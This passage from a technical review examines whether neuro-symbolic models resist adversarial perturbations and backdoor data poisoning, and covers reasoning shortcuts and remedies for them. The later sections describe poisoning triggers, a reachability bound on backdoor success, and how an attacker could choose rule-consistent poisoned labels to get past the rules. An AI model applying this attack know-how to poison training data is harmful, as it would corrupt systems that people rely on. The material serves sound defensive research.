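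| Count of 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 0.314 | 0.071–0.090 | 66.9% | 89.3–91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 0.972 | 0.943–0.973 | 2.2% | 1.9–4.1% |
| Leaf identification | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 0.600 | 0.679–0.786 | 34.5% | 18.2–26.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 0.664 | 0.810–0.869 | 29.0% | 11.1–16.2% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 0.713 | 0.971–0.990 | 20.8% | 0.7–2.1% |

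The programs make the models harder to fool on all four digit tasks but easier to fool on leaves, speech and Pathfinder. On CIFAR-10, the attack defeats almost everything.

On CIFAR-10, three of the four neuro-symbolic models are more accurate under attack than the neural model, although Richards and colleagues write that the neural model does better. The neural model scores 2.2%, while the neuro-symbolic models score 1.9% with k = 1, 4.1% with k = 3, 2.5% with k = 5 and 2.9% with k = 10. But these results don't show that the rules make a model more robust.

 

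The gaps are too small to show that either model is harder to fool, because the success rates varied by 0.03 for the neural model and 0.06 for the neuro-symbolic one when the researchers repeated the training with a quarter of the data.

### Why exact arithmetic helps

The sum of five digits has the most striking results, but they are weak evidence about robustness because the neural model never learned the task. It was wrong on 72% of inputs even before they were altered. There are 46 possible totals, and some are extremely rare. For example, only one combination in 100,000 adds up to 0.

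Counting the 3s and 4s among five digits is a better test. Both kinds of model are about 98% accurate on unaltered images, but the attack reduces the neural model's accuracy to 66.9% and the neuro-symbolic models' accuracy to around 90%.

The results on sums suggest where the advantage comes from: the models with k = 3 lose almost exactly as much accuracy as the digit reader's errors alone would cause. If the digit reader withstands the attack on 97% of images, a program that adds exactly should be right on 94.1% of two-digit sums, 91.3% of three-digit sums and 85.9% of five-digit sums, barring errors that cancel out. The models scored 94.2%, 91.3% and 86.3%.

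The addition rule helps because it adds no errors of its own, although it doesn't correct any. The neural model has to learn addition from examples, and its trained layers can turn a slight disturbance in the digits into a wrong total. With more digits, the neural model has more to learn, and the gap between the two models grows.

Training on less data also widens the gap. With 5% of the data, the neural model was right on 17.8% of unaltered three-digit sums and the neuro-symbolic model on 91.7%, with attack success rates of 0.724 and 0.115. On counting among three digits with 25% of the data, both models were 97.8% accurate and the attack success rates were 0.120 and 0.075, a modest advantage for the neuro-symbolic model at equal accuracy.

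The attack was also mild for handwritten digits. Chen and Zhao allowed changes almost four times as large.

### Why the other concepts did not help

For CIFAR-10, Richards and colleagues described the ten classes with 11 concepts, such as "is a mammal", "has wheels" and "has retractable claws". They chose the fewest concepts that would tell all the classes apart, which leaves little redundancy. Cats and dogs differ only in whether they have retractable claws, and cars and planes only in whether they have wings. Eight of the ten classes are one concept away from another class, so d_min is 1 and, by the error-correction argument, the concepts should give no protection. Some concepts are also hard to see, since a plane in flight counts as having wheels even when it has retracted them.

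The leaf concepts are visible features: five shapes, six kinds of margin and four textures, which together identify 11 species. But this better grounding wasn't enough to make the models hard to fool. All three attributes come from one network with three output layers, so an attacker can disturb them together. The training set had only 40 images per species, and the results show no clear trend with k. The model with k = 5 was the most accurate of the three neuro-symbolic models and also the easiest to fool.

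The speech task has 13 short words, the digits from "zero" to "nine" plus "hey", "yes" and "no". The network outputs 144 facts, one for each of 24 speech sounds in each of six positions, and the program lists the sounds that make up each word. This result is more surprising, because spelling rules produced CARE's largest gain in certified accuracy. One difference is that a single network reads all the sounds here. Another is that the researchers trained the neural and neuro-symbolic models with different loss functions, so the rules may not be the only cause of the gap. With k = 20, the program did reduce the difference in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers from 6.5 points to 2.6.

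### Pathfinder

In Pathfinder, the model gets a 32-by-32-pixel image of dots and curved lines and must determine whether a line connects the dots. The neuro-symbolic model's neural network outputs the probability that each of the 1,024 pixels contains a dot and the probability that each of the 1,984 pairs of neighboring pixels is linked. The model's symbolic program then searches for a chain of links from one dot to another.

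Richards and colleagues plotted these facts over the images and found them unrelated to the real dots and lines. The network marked the same path in the same region of every image, and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. This failure is called a reasoning shortcut, and Marconato and colleagues set out the theory of it. The shortcut didn't reduce accuracy without an attack, which was about 73% for both kinds of model. Under attack, accuracy fell to 20.8% for the neural model and to 2.1% or less for the neuro-symbolic models.

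The researchers conclude that shortcuts make a model more vulnerable. This is plausible, since an attacker needs to flip only one dot, but they tested only one task and had no shortcut-free neuro-symbolic model for comparison. The program was also so slow that they limited the attack to ten steps, and a longer attack might have made the neural model fail too. The plots are a stronger point in favor of the approach, because they revealed a fault that the accuracy figures did not show, and a plain network has no named concepts to plot.

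### Could Scallop have weakened the attack?

The attacks follow gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the answer. If a defense distorts the gradients, the attack fails even though a successful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how it can arise unintentionally, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons a defense looks effective until someone breaks it.

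Scallop's shortened calculation could have this effect. In the example above, a small rise in the second image's probability of "1" raises the exact probability of the total 3 by 0.2 times as much. With k = 1, Scallop has dropped the proof 2 + 1, so the computed probability doesn't change and the gradient is zero. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) notes the same problem in an earlier system, where partial proofs outside the top K received no gradient. An attacker wants to raise the probability of digits that currently look unlikely, and Scallop tends to drop the proofs that use those digits.

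In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) class the top-k method as a biased approximation. They found that such approximations had trouble training networks on problems that exact methods could still solve easily. An attack uses the same kind of search as training but adjusts pixels instead of weights, so it may have the same trouble.

Richards and colleagues varied k after training, but for a different reason. They suspected that including unlikely proofs might give an attacker more to exploit. Reducing k to 1 lowered the attack success rate on three-digit sums from 0.066 to 0.062 for one model and from 0.067 to 0.065 for the other. The direction is consistent with masking, but the drop is tiny. The test is also weak, because a three-digit total can have up to 75 proofs and the original models used only three or five of them. Reducing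 k made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or the leaves. This is unsurprising for CIFAR-10, where the table of concepts gives each class a single description, so there are few proofs to drop.

Two other results suggest that masking isn't the main explanation. First, the neuro-symbolic models also lost less accuracy than the neural model on digits altered by fog, blur, rotation and other corruptions, which involve no gradients. On three-digit sums, they lost 35% of their accuracy and the neural model lost 48%. On counting among five digits, the losses were about 14% and 28%. Second, the digit reader's apparent robustness per digit stayed at 97% as the number of dropped proofs grew from a handful to thousands. It should have risen if dropped proofs were blocking the attack.

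According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), standard checks for gradient masking include whether attacks that use gradients beat those that don't, whether larger perturbation budgets make attacks more successful, and whether an unlimited budget lets them succeed every time. Failing a check suggests masking, but passing them all doesn't rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a counterexample to a widely used list of five signs of masking.

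Digit addition allows a more direct check. MNIST has a label for every digit, so an attacker can target the digit reader and then pass the altered images to the program, without needing gradients through Scallop. For two digits, setting k to 10 would also make the calculation exact, because no total has more than ten proofs. Richards and colleagues do not report either test.

### Programs without gradients

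This problem is more serious for ISED ("infer, sample, estimate, descend"), a method the same laboratory later introduced in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024). ISED samples concept values from the network's probabilities, runs the program on them and uses the results to estimate how to adjust the network. The program needs no gradient, so it can be ordinary Python code or even a call to a language model. An attacker who relies on gradients from the final answer would fail against such a program but could still attack the concepts directly, so a robustness test has to attack them directly too.

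Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, applied ISED to recognizing aircraft in two image collections. It was slightly less accurate than a standard network (89.7% against 92.1% on RarePlanes, and 91.1% against 92.5% on MTARSI), but analysts could trace its wrong answers to the attribute that the network had misread. The researchers also built a tool that generates the attribute tables and the model's design from a plain-language description, which saves much of the manual work. The abstract's case for assurance rests on being able to trace errors, and it gives no results under attack.

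### A matched test of concepts without rules

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts without hand-written rules. It compares a concept bottleneck model with a standard classifier that uses the same pretrained network. Earlier studies had disagreed about concept bottleneck models. One found that they resisted weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks, while another found that their concepts were fragile and gave attackers a new target.

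Zhang and colleagues made their test images with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They could shift those numbers slightly, which changes the picture smoothly, or flip named concepts before the generator drew it. When the changes to bird images were chosen to fool the models, the concept model was more robust than the standard classifier to shifts in the numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts. This may partly explain the earlier disagreement, since the studies measured different things.

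Under random changes, the concept model was not generally more stable than the standard classifier. On the birds, its answers changed more often at every strength of change, although the difference was statistically significant only at five flipped concepts. Adding concepts didn't reliably help. On a set of ten everyday categories, the concept model was slightly more stable than the standard one with 27 concepts (its answer changed in 9.29% of cases, against 9.42%) and slightly less stable with 36 (3.11% against 2.65%). The researchers suggest that some of the extra concepts were correlated, which would limit their value as independent evidence. They tested only generated images on which both models initially agreed, and caution that their results don't replace tests with altered pixels.

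## Can a model obey its rules while misreading its input?

The neuro-symbolic models in Pathfinder could learn a reasoning shortcut because training checked only their final answers, and more than one reading of the images produced those answers. Such shortcuts can arise without an attacker, even with perfect rules and unlimited data.

### Two readings that fit the same sums

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has to learn to read images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data contain only two facts: a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and a 1 and a 2 add up to 3. Here are two readings that fit both facts:

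| Image shows | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model that assigns a probability of 1 to either reading also assigns a probability of 1 to the correct total, so its loss is −ln 1 = 0. Further training therefore won't correct the shortcut, even with more images of the same pairs. The error appears only with a new pair, such as two images of a 1, which add up to 2 under the intended reading and 4 under the shortcut.

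Other readings also fit. The image of a 0 can take any of the four values, which determines the value for the image of a 3. The image of a 1 can then take either of the two remaining values, so there are eight one-to-one readings, seven of which are shortcuts.

In general, let g be the true concepts in an image and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from them. A reading α replaces the true concepts g with the learned concepts α(g). It is a shortcut if

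β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some possible g.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of shortcuts equals the number of readings that satisfy the first condition, minus the intended one. The proof assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one answer.

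### Where shortcuts come from

The count depends on four things: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the perception network.

A rule allows shortcuts when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. With two yes-or-no concepts A and B, coded as 1 and 0, the rule "2A + B" gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a correct answer determines both concepts. The rule "A or B" gives the same answer for three of them. A driving rule such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" has this form, so a model can confuse red lights with pedestrians and still stop every time it should. If M combinations lead to one answer, a model can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. For the rule "exactly one of A and B is true", each of the two answers has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16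 mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts even when the training data contain every combination.

More varied data can remove some shortcuts. In the four-digit example, adding two training examples, a pair of 1s with the total 2 and a pair of 0s with the total 0, leaves only the intended reading. The full digit-addition task contains such a pair for every digit, and the totals 0, 2, 4 and so on are all different, so the task has no shortcuts provided the same network reads each image separately.

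A model's architecture can affect whether it learns a shortcut. A network that processes both images together can swap the digits and still get the sum right, because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. Marconato and colleagues trained models on every combination of digits and kept only those that fit the answers almost perfectly. Among models that processed both images together, 97% of those built with DeepProbLog had learned a shortcut, as had 83% of those trained with the semantic loss and all of those built with Logic Tensor Networks, which translate rules into fuzzy logic. None of the models that processed each image separately had learned one.

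Separate reading also removed every shortcut in a task about whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, but this result depends on the number of bits. A reader that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere gets every three-bit answer wrong, so training corrects it. With two bits, the swap leaves every answer unchanged, so the shortcut remains.

A loss that measures only the answers cannot distinguish between interpretations of the input that yield the correct answers, so most remedies add something to the loss.

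### Checking a task before training

The count depends on the task and not on a trained model, so developers can look for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a test suite that includes a tool for this called countrss. The tool translates the conditions on a reading into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions. For the three-bit task, it found 24 readings with all the data, including the intended one, and 192 with a single training example.

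Takemura and colleagues instead check whether the rules and data leave exactly one reading. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete. A single alternative reading is enough to show that a task has shortcuts, but ruling them all out may require an enormous search. Testing only for swaps between two labels can miss shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to read weekday names from examples that give only the number of days from one weekday to the next occurrence of another. Swapping only Monday and Tuesday would produce errors, but shifting all seven names by one day would not.

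Their method can also propose extra constraints, such as a label for one image. In the four-digit example, labelling the 1 reduces the eight one-to-one readings to two, not four as they say, because the label also determines the 2 but the model can still swap the 0 and the 3. Labelling the 0 as well removes the last shortcut.

### Right answers with wrong concepts

rsbench also measures how often trained models learn the wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues compared two neuro-symbolic systems with three other models on three tasks. In the first, the models add pairs of digits that are either both even or both odd. In the second, they decide whether images of colored shapes follow the same pattern. The third uses computer-generated traffic scenes, and the models choose which driving actions are allowed. The scores are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number,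 here from 0 to 100:

| Model | Sums: answers | Sums: concepts | Shapes: answers | Shapes: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Ordinary network | 57 | 7 | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 |
| CLIP, a pretrained image network | 62 | 4 | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 |

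DeepProbLog's sums are the clearest case of a model obeying its rules while misreading its input. It scored 94 on the totals but 6 on the digits, and used only about half of the ten digit values. Some of the other low concept scores have a simpler explanation. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, scored only 66 on the totals, so they had partly failed to learn the task.

The table doesn't show that rules make concepts worse, because the models' concepts came from different sources. The concept bottleneck model received some concept labels, including 100 labelled examples for the sums. The ordinary network and CLIP have no named concepts, so the researchers had to extract concepts afterwards with a method that can add noise.

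To test how wrong concepts affect answers when the rules change, the researchers turned the car into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The answer score fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog, from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks, and from 93 to 47 for the ordinary network. CLIP, a pretrained network without rules, lost least, falling from 90 to 81. The two neuro-symbolic systems did better than the ordinary network but worse than CLIP, although reusing concepts under new rules is supposed to be a strength of neuro-symbolic systems.

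### What the remedies cost and achieve

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images. Marconato and colleagues tested it on even-odd sums with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in the training data. They also tried two remedies that need no labels. A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and a description of its style, which should stop the model from giving a 2 and a 5 the same name. An entropy penalty encourages the model to use all the digit values about equally often. The table gives concept F1 scores for models that read each image separately:

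| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the same models scored between 85 and 99 on the answers. No single remedy worked reliably. Reconstruction failed because a shortcut can be one-to-one. If a model reads every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2, the second network can still redraw both digits correctly.

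It is more surprising that concept labels failed when used on their own. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the training settings by answer accuracy, which doesn't measure how good the concepts are.

Real images are harder. On BDD-OIA, a dashcam image dataset, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor. In many images, annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. Reconstruction is also less practical here, because the second network would have to redraw a whole street.

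Training on several tasks at once works well if the tasks complement each other. When models learned both the sum and the product of the same digit pairs, all three methods reached concept scores above 98. They scored 0 with sums alone and between 38 and 78 with products alone. This approach requires a second set of answers for every image, and someone has to find a suitable second task. Exchanging 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), so Marconato and colleagues are wrong to claim in their overview that sums and products rule out every shortcut for these pairs.

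More recent work aims to use fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, a few labelled examples of each concept. The network places similar images close together and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. According to the overview, one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the images of each concept form separate clusters. That is a demanding condition for street scenes, and the overview lists prototypes among the remedies that have not eliminated shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Another drawback, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), is that developers still have to design a loss by hand for each task. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change the architecture, encoding rules and constraints in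 a single matrix. They conclude that how developers connect the logic to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts.

### Models that flag their own doubtful concepts

If some shortcuts remain, a model can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident about them, partly because of how they represent probabilities. In the two-bit task, when the images show a 1 and a 0, the intended reading is (1, 0) and the shortcut is (0, 1), so a suitably uncertain model would give each a probability of 0.5. Many perception networks can't do this because they output a separate probability for each bit and multiply them. If each bit has a probability of 0.5, all four combinations get 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty in one of the two readings.

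According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, BEARS avoids this by training several perception networks and encouraging them to find different readings. It averages their predictions, so the result is uncertain where the networks disagree, and a concept they all agree on is probably sound. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, but using that many multiplies the computation needed for training. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, needs only one network, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS. Neither method corrects a concept, but both can show people which concepts to label first.

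### What a logical trace is worth as evidence

A shortcut does no harm if a system only needs to give the right answer under the same rules and conditions, but both claims made for neuro-symbolic systems go further than that.

The robustness claim relies on using concepts to check one another. The earlier system, which knows only a stop sign and a priority-road sign, can in theory correct one forged concept. But if it learned only from the names of the signs, it could infer the shape and the word from the color. All three concepts would be correct on every training image, yet forging the color would change them all. Concept labels for those two signs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the labels are also perfectly correlated. The training data would need new combinations, such as a white octagon.

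The problem with the evidence claim is that a reasoning trace starts from the model's concepts. Suppose a model has swapped "red light" and "pedestrian". When it stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives a red light as the reason. The logic is valid and the action is right, but the explanation is false. Under the ambulance rule, the same model could drive on towards a pedestrian while its trace recorded a permitted crossing at a red light. Neither a trace nor a formal proof about the concept "pedestrian" is evidence about real pedestrians unless something else shows that the concept has its intended meaning.

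Named concepts can make the fault visible, as they did in Pathfinder, but only if someone compares them with what the images show. Reading the traces is not enough, because a model that swaps concepts still produces sensible ones. The usual tool for this comparison is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns each possible name to each true concept. Simpler measures can miss the fault. For example, rsbench's collapse score detects a model that merges several digits into one, but not one that swaps two digits.

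If the model has only swapped its concepts' names, engineers can rename them afterwards, but renaming can't restore a distinction the model lost by merging two concepts. Systems whose detectors learn from concept labels, such as Chen and Zhao's circuits, are less prone to these errors.

A team can check a model's concepts without labels, but the check is weaker. If several models trained on the same answers disagree about a concept, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also agree because they all learned the same shortcut. A safety argument therefore needs labeled images, including some with combinations of concepts that are rare in the training data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 independent, representative images of pedestrians without a single miss, whether or not the model uses rules.

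## Do rules stop an attacker who has poisoned the training data?

The attacks described so far alter an image after training. Backdoor attacks instead poison the training data to teach the model to respond to a trigger. Rules might seem a natural defense because a rule layer gives only answers that follow from the concepts, while an ordinary network can learn to connect a trigger with any answer.

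*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepProbLog, the system behind the two-line digit program. It compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that had the same encoder (the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers), data and training settings. The two models differed only in the last step, which was a trained layer in the ordinary network and a logic program over concepts in DeepProbLog. As in the Scallop experiments, neither model had extra detectors or concept labels.

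There were four tasks:

- **Addition:** the model receives an image of one digit and a second digit as a plain number, and gives their sum.
- **Multiplication:** the same, but with the product.
- **Clothing:** the model receives an image of a garment and the name of another item, and names the garment. A rule requires the two to suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body.
- **Driving:** the model derives 21 yes-or-no concepts from a computer-generated traffic scene and decides whether the car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

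In the first three tasks, the attacker can alter the image but not the second digit or item, which is therefore trusted context. The driving task has no trusted context.

The attacker supplies training data, as a contractor might, but has no access to the program or the training procedure. The attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the training images and changes their labels. The researchers used four published kinds of trigger: a small visible patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the whole image (WaNet), a faint pattern spread across the image (FTrojan) and a fake reflection (ReFool). In a targeted attack, every poisoned example gets the same label, for instance 13. In an untargeted attack, each poisoned example's label changes to a different one, usually the next in order, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

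They define the attack success rate over test inputs that the poisoned model answers correctly without the trigger. For targeted attacks, they exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the target. The rate is the share of the remaining inputs for which the trigger produces the target. For untargeted attacks, it is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the trigger is added.

### Which answers can a forged digit produce?

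Suppose the attacker wants the multiplication model to output 24 whenever the trigger appears. If the trigger makes the perception network read the image as a 3, the product is 24 only when the trusted digit is 8, and if it makes the network read a 4, the trusted digit must be 6. The perception network doesn't receive the trusted digit as input, so it can't adjust its reading to make the product 24.

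Corallo and colleagues call the attacker's best possible result the reachability of a target. For a target answer t,

reachability(t) = max over z of the share of trusted digits c for which the program turns z and c into t,

where z is the forged concept. The calculation tries each forged concept, counts how often the program would then give the target, and keeps the highest share. If the ten trusted digits are equally common, multiplication gives these values:

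- For the target 0, forging a 0 works with every trusted digit, so the reachability is 1.0.
- For the target 24, forging a 3, 4, 6 or 8 works with exactly one trusted digit each, so it is 0.1.
- For the target 13, no two digits have this product, so it is 0.

In digit addition, a forged digit produces a given sum with at most one value of the trusted digit, so no target sum has a reachability above 0.1. If the trigger always produces the same concept, the attack success rate cannot exceed the target's reachability. A developer can compute this limit from the rules and the trusted inputs before training. An attacker who knows the rules can use the same calculation to pick the best target.

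### How often the targeted attacks worked

FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks, even against the ordinary network, although it worked on plain digit recognition. The researchers' overall averages include it anyway, which makes DeepProbLog look safer than it is. For the product 0, for example, their average is 0.766, but the three methods that worked average 0.958. The table gives averages for those three methods only, with reachability based on the trusted inputs that occurred in the test:

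| Target | Reachability | Success against ordinary network | Success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 | 0.100 | 0.917 | 0.045 |
| Sum 9 | 0.105 | 0.915 | 0.099 |
| Sum 13 | 0.105 | 0.911 | 0.092 |
| Product 0 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Product 1 | 0.103 | 0.874 | 0.047 |
| Product 13 | 0.000 | 0.794 | 0.000 |
| Product 24 | 0.102 | 0.835 | 0.085 |
| Product 81 | 0.100 | 0.884 | 0.040 |
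| Bag | 0.812 | 0.995 | 0.808 |
| Trousers | 0.810 | 0.987 | 0.807 |
| Ankle boot | 0.566 | 0.986 | 0.560 |
| T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.986 | 0.581 |

The program makes a large difference wherever the target rarely fits the trusted context, but none for the product 0. Bags and trousers suit every season, and no other item in the collection belongs on the same part of the body, so they go with nine of the ten possible items. The rules therefore stop few attacks that target bags or trousers. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed in these experiments, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the poisoning in either model.

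The arithmetic figures need caution because they seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the target. When the trusted digit is 0, every product is 0, so none of these inputs should count toward the target 0, yet the breakdown by trusted digit lists 1,033 of them. FTrojan, which had no effect, still scores 0.190 for the product 0 against both models, and 19 of the 100 digit pairs have that product. Similarly, ten of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so an attack that did nothing would score about 0.10 for the sum 9. DeepProbLog's 0.099 therefore doesn't show that the attack reached its limit, and the program may protect the sums better than the table suggests.

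The clothing task is better evidence for the reachability calculation. When the target was "bag", at least 99.9% of the triggered images produced "bag" with each of the nine compatible trusted items, but none did when the trusted item was also a bag.

### Blocking an answer nobody would want

In the driving task, all 21 concepts come from the image that the attacker controls. Reachability then has only two possible values. It is 1 if any combination of concepts yields the target, and 0 if none does. The averages here cover all four kinds of trigger:

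| Target | Reachability | Success against ordinary network | Success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.837 | 0.826 |
| No action | 1 | 0.847 | 0.832 |
| Forward and stop | 0 | 0.823 | 0.000 |

(The researchers' own summary gives lower averages for DeepProbLog, such as 0.684 for "forward", which don't match the rates they report for the individual methods.)

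The program derives "forward" and "stop" from the same group of concepts, so that it can never output both at once. But an attacker is unlikely to want that contradictory command. Someone trying to cause a crash would aim for "forward" at a red light, and that attack works about as often as it does against the ordinary network. The program has a rule against driving forward when there is an obstacle, but the rule relies on the perception network to detect the obstacle in the same triggered image, and the network can learn to omit it.

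"No action" never occurs in the original data, so the models could only learn it from the poisoned examples. DeepProbLog learned it nearly as well as the ordinary network did, because no rule forbids it.

Reachability shows which attacks must fail, but these results also show that it doesn't predict how well the others will work. Corallo and colleagues write that reachability entirely determines how robust a neuro-symbolic model is against backdoors, but "stop" has a reachability of 1 with every trigger, and its success rate against DeepProbLog ranged from 0.475 for the warped images to 0.984 for the patch.

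### The network still learns the trigger

The rules could in principle protect a model by keeping the perception network from learning the trigger or by blocking the trigger's effect on the answer. Corallo and colleagues found that triggered images formed a separate cluster in the encoder's representations in DeepProbLog, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The cluster appeared earlier than in the ordinary network.

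A cluster alone isn't proof of a backdoor, since a network may represent images with a white patch differently simply because the patch is visible. The untargeted attacks are stronger evidence. In each cell, the first number is the success rate against the ordinary network and the second is the rate against DeepProbLog:

| Task | Patch | Warping | Faint pattern | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
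| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.302 / 0.199 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.851 / 0.849 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

The rules help somewhat with clothing and not at all with driving. The warped images fooled DeepProbLog much more often than the ordinary network (0.864 against 0.556). This gap seems to depend on how subtle the warping is, since it nearly disappeared (0.881 against 0.858) when the researchers doubled the warping's strength in a preliminary test. With the weaker warping, the ordinary network's results also varied widely from run to run, while DeepProbLog learned the trigger every time.

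Addition gives so little protection because the poisoned labels fit the rule. Suppose an image shows a 5 and the trusted digit is 8. The correct answer is 13, and the attacker changes the label to 14. DeepProbLog can fit this label by reading the triggered 5 as a 6. The same reading fits every other poisoned 5, whatever the trusted digit, because raising the digit by one always raises the sum by one. This works for every digit except 9, which has no next digit. The model's errors followed this pattern. It had learned the backdoor and still added correctly, so most answers were exactly one too high.

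Multiplication is the exception, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to the large number of possible answers. A more specific explanation may be that most poisoned labels in this task contradict the program, so the network learns little from them. For example, when a 5 is multiplied by a trusted 8, the product is 40 and the attacker's label would be 41. No digit multiplied by 8 gives 41, so DeepProbLog cannot fit the label, whichever digit it assigns to the image of the 5.

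If this is right, the protection comes from the attacker's poor choice of labels. An attacker who knows that the task is multiplication could label each product as if the triggered 5 were a 6, which gives 48 with a trusted 8 and 18 with a trusted 3. These labels are wrong but consistent with the program for every trusted digit. The attack should then work about as well as it does in addition, except when the trusted digit is 0, because the product is 0 either way. Corallo and colleagues did not test such labels.

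### An attack whose labels obey the rules

A smaller study did use labels of this kind, on a different system called Logic Tensor Networks. In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guranda (2025) attacked a model that had to add two digits, both given as images. Guranda put a white square on the first image in 10% of the training pairs, treated that image as a 1, and recalculated the sum. A 4 followed by a 5 would therefore be labelled 6 instead of 9. The success rate here is the share of test images with the white square that the model reads as a 1.

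The attack succeeded every time with a 6-by-6-pixel square in the center of the image, while the model still got 95% of ordinary sums right. With a 4-by-4-pixel square, it succeeded on 89% of images when the square was in the center but only 12% when it was in the bottom right corner. The network probably relies more on the center, where the digits are. Against an ordinary digit classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.93% of images with the same small square in the corner, but the two results aren't directly comparable because that classifier was trained on digit labels, which are easier to poison than sums.

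When Guranda put the square on both images, the success rate, measured on readings of single digits, was 0%. She attributes this to ambiguity, since the poisoned label is always 2, and 0 + 2 fits it as well as 1 + 1. This rate understates the attack's effect on sums. With 6-by-6 squares in the center of both images, the model gave the attacker's sum of 2 in 45% of cases.

The metric can also overstate an attack's success. In a version with two-digit numbers, squares in the corner of the tens digits had a success rate of 100%, but the model got only 0.3% of ordinary sums right. A model that read every image as a 1 would produce similar figures, and anyone who tested it would notice that it was broken. With 6-by-6 squares in the center, however, the backdoor worked. The model got 95% of ordinary sums right and read 97% of the triggered digits as a 1. Guranda used a single random seed, and some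 figures differ between her tables and her text, so small differences between the settings mean little. It is still fairly clear that a rule gives little protection when the poisoned labels are consistent with it.

### What if the attacker controls more?

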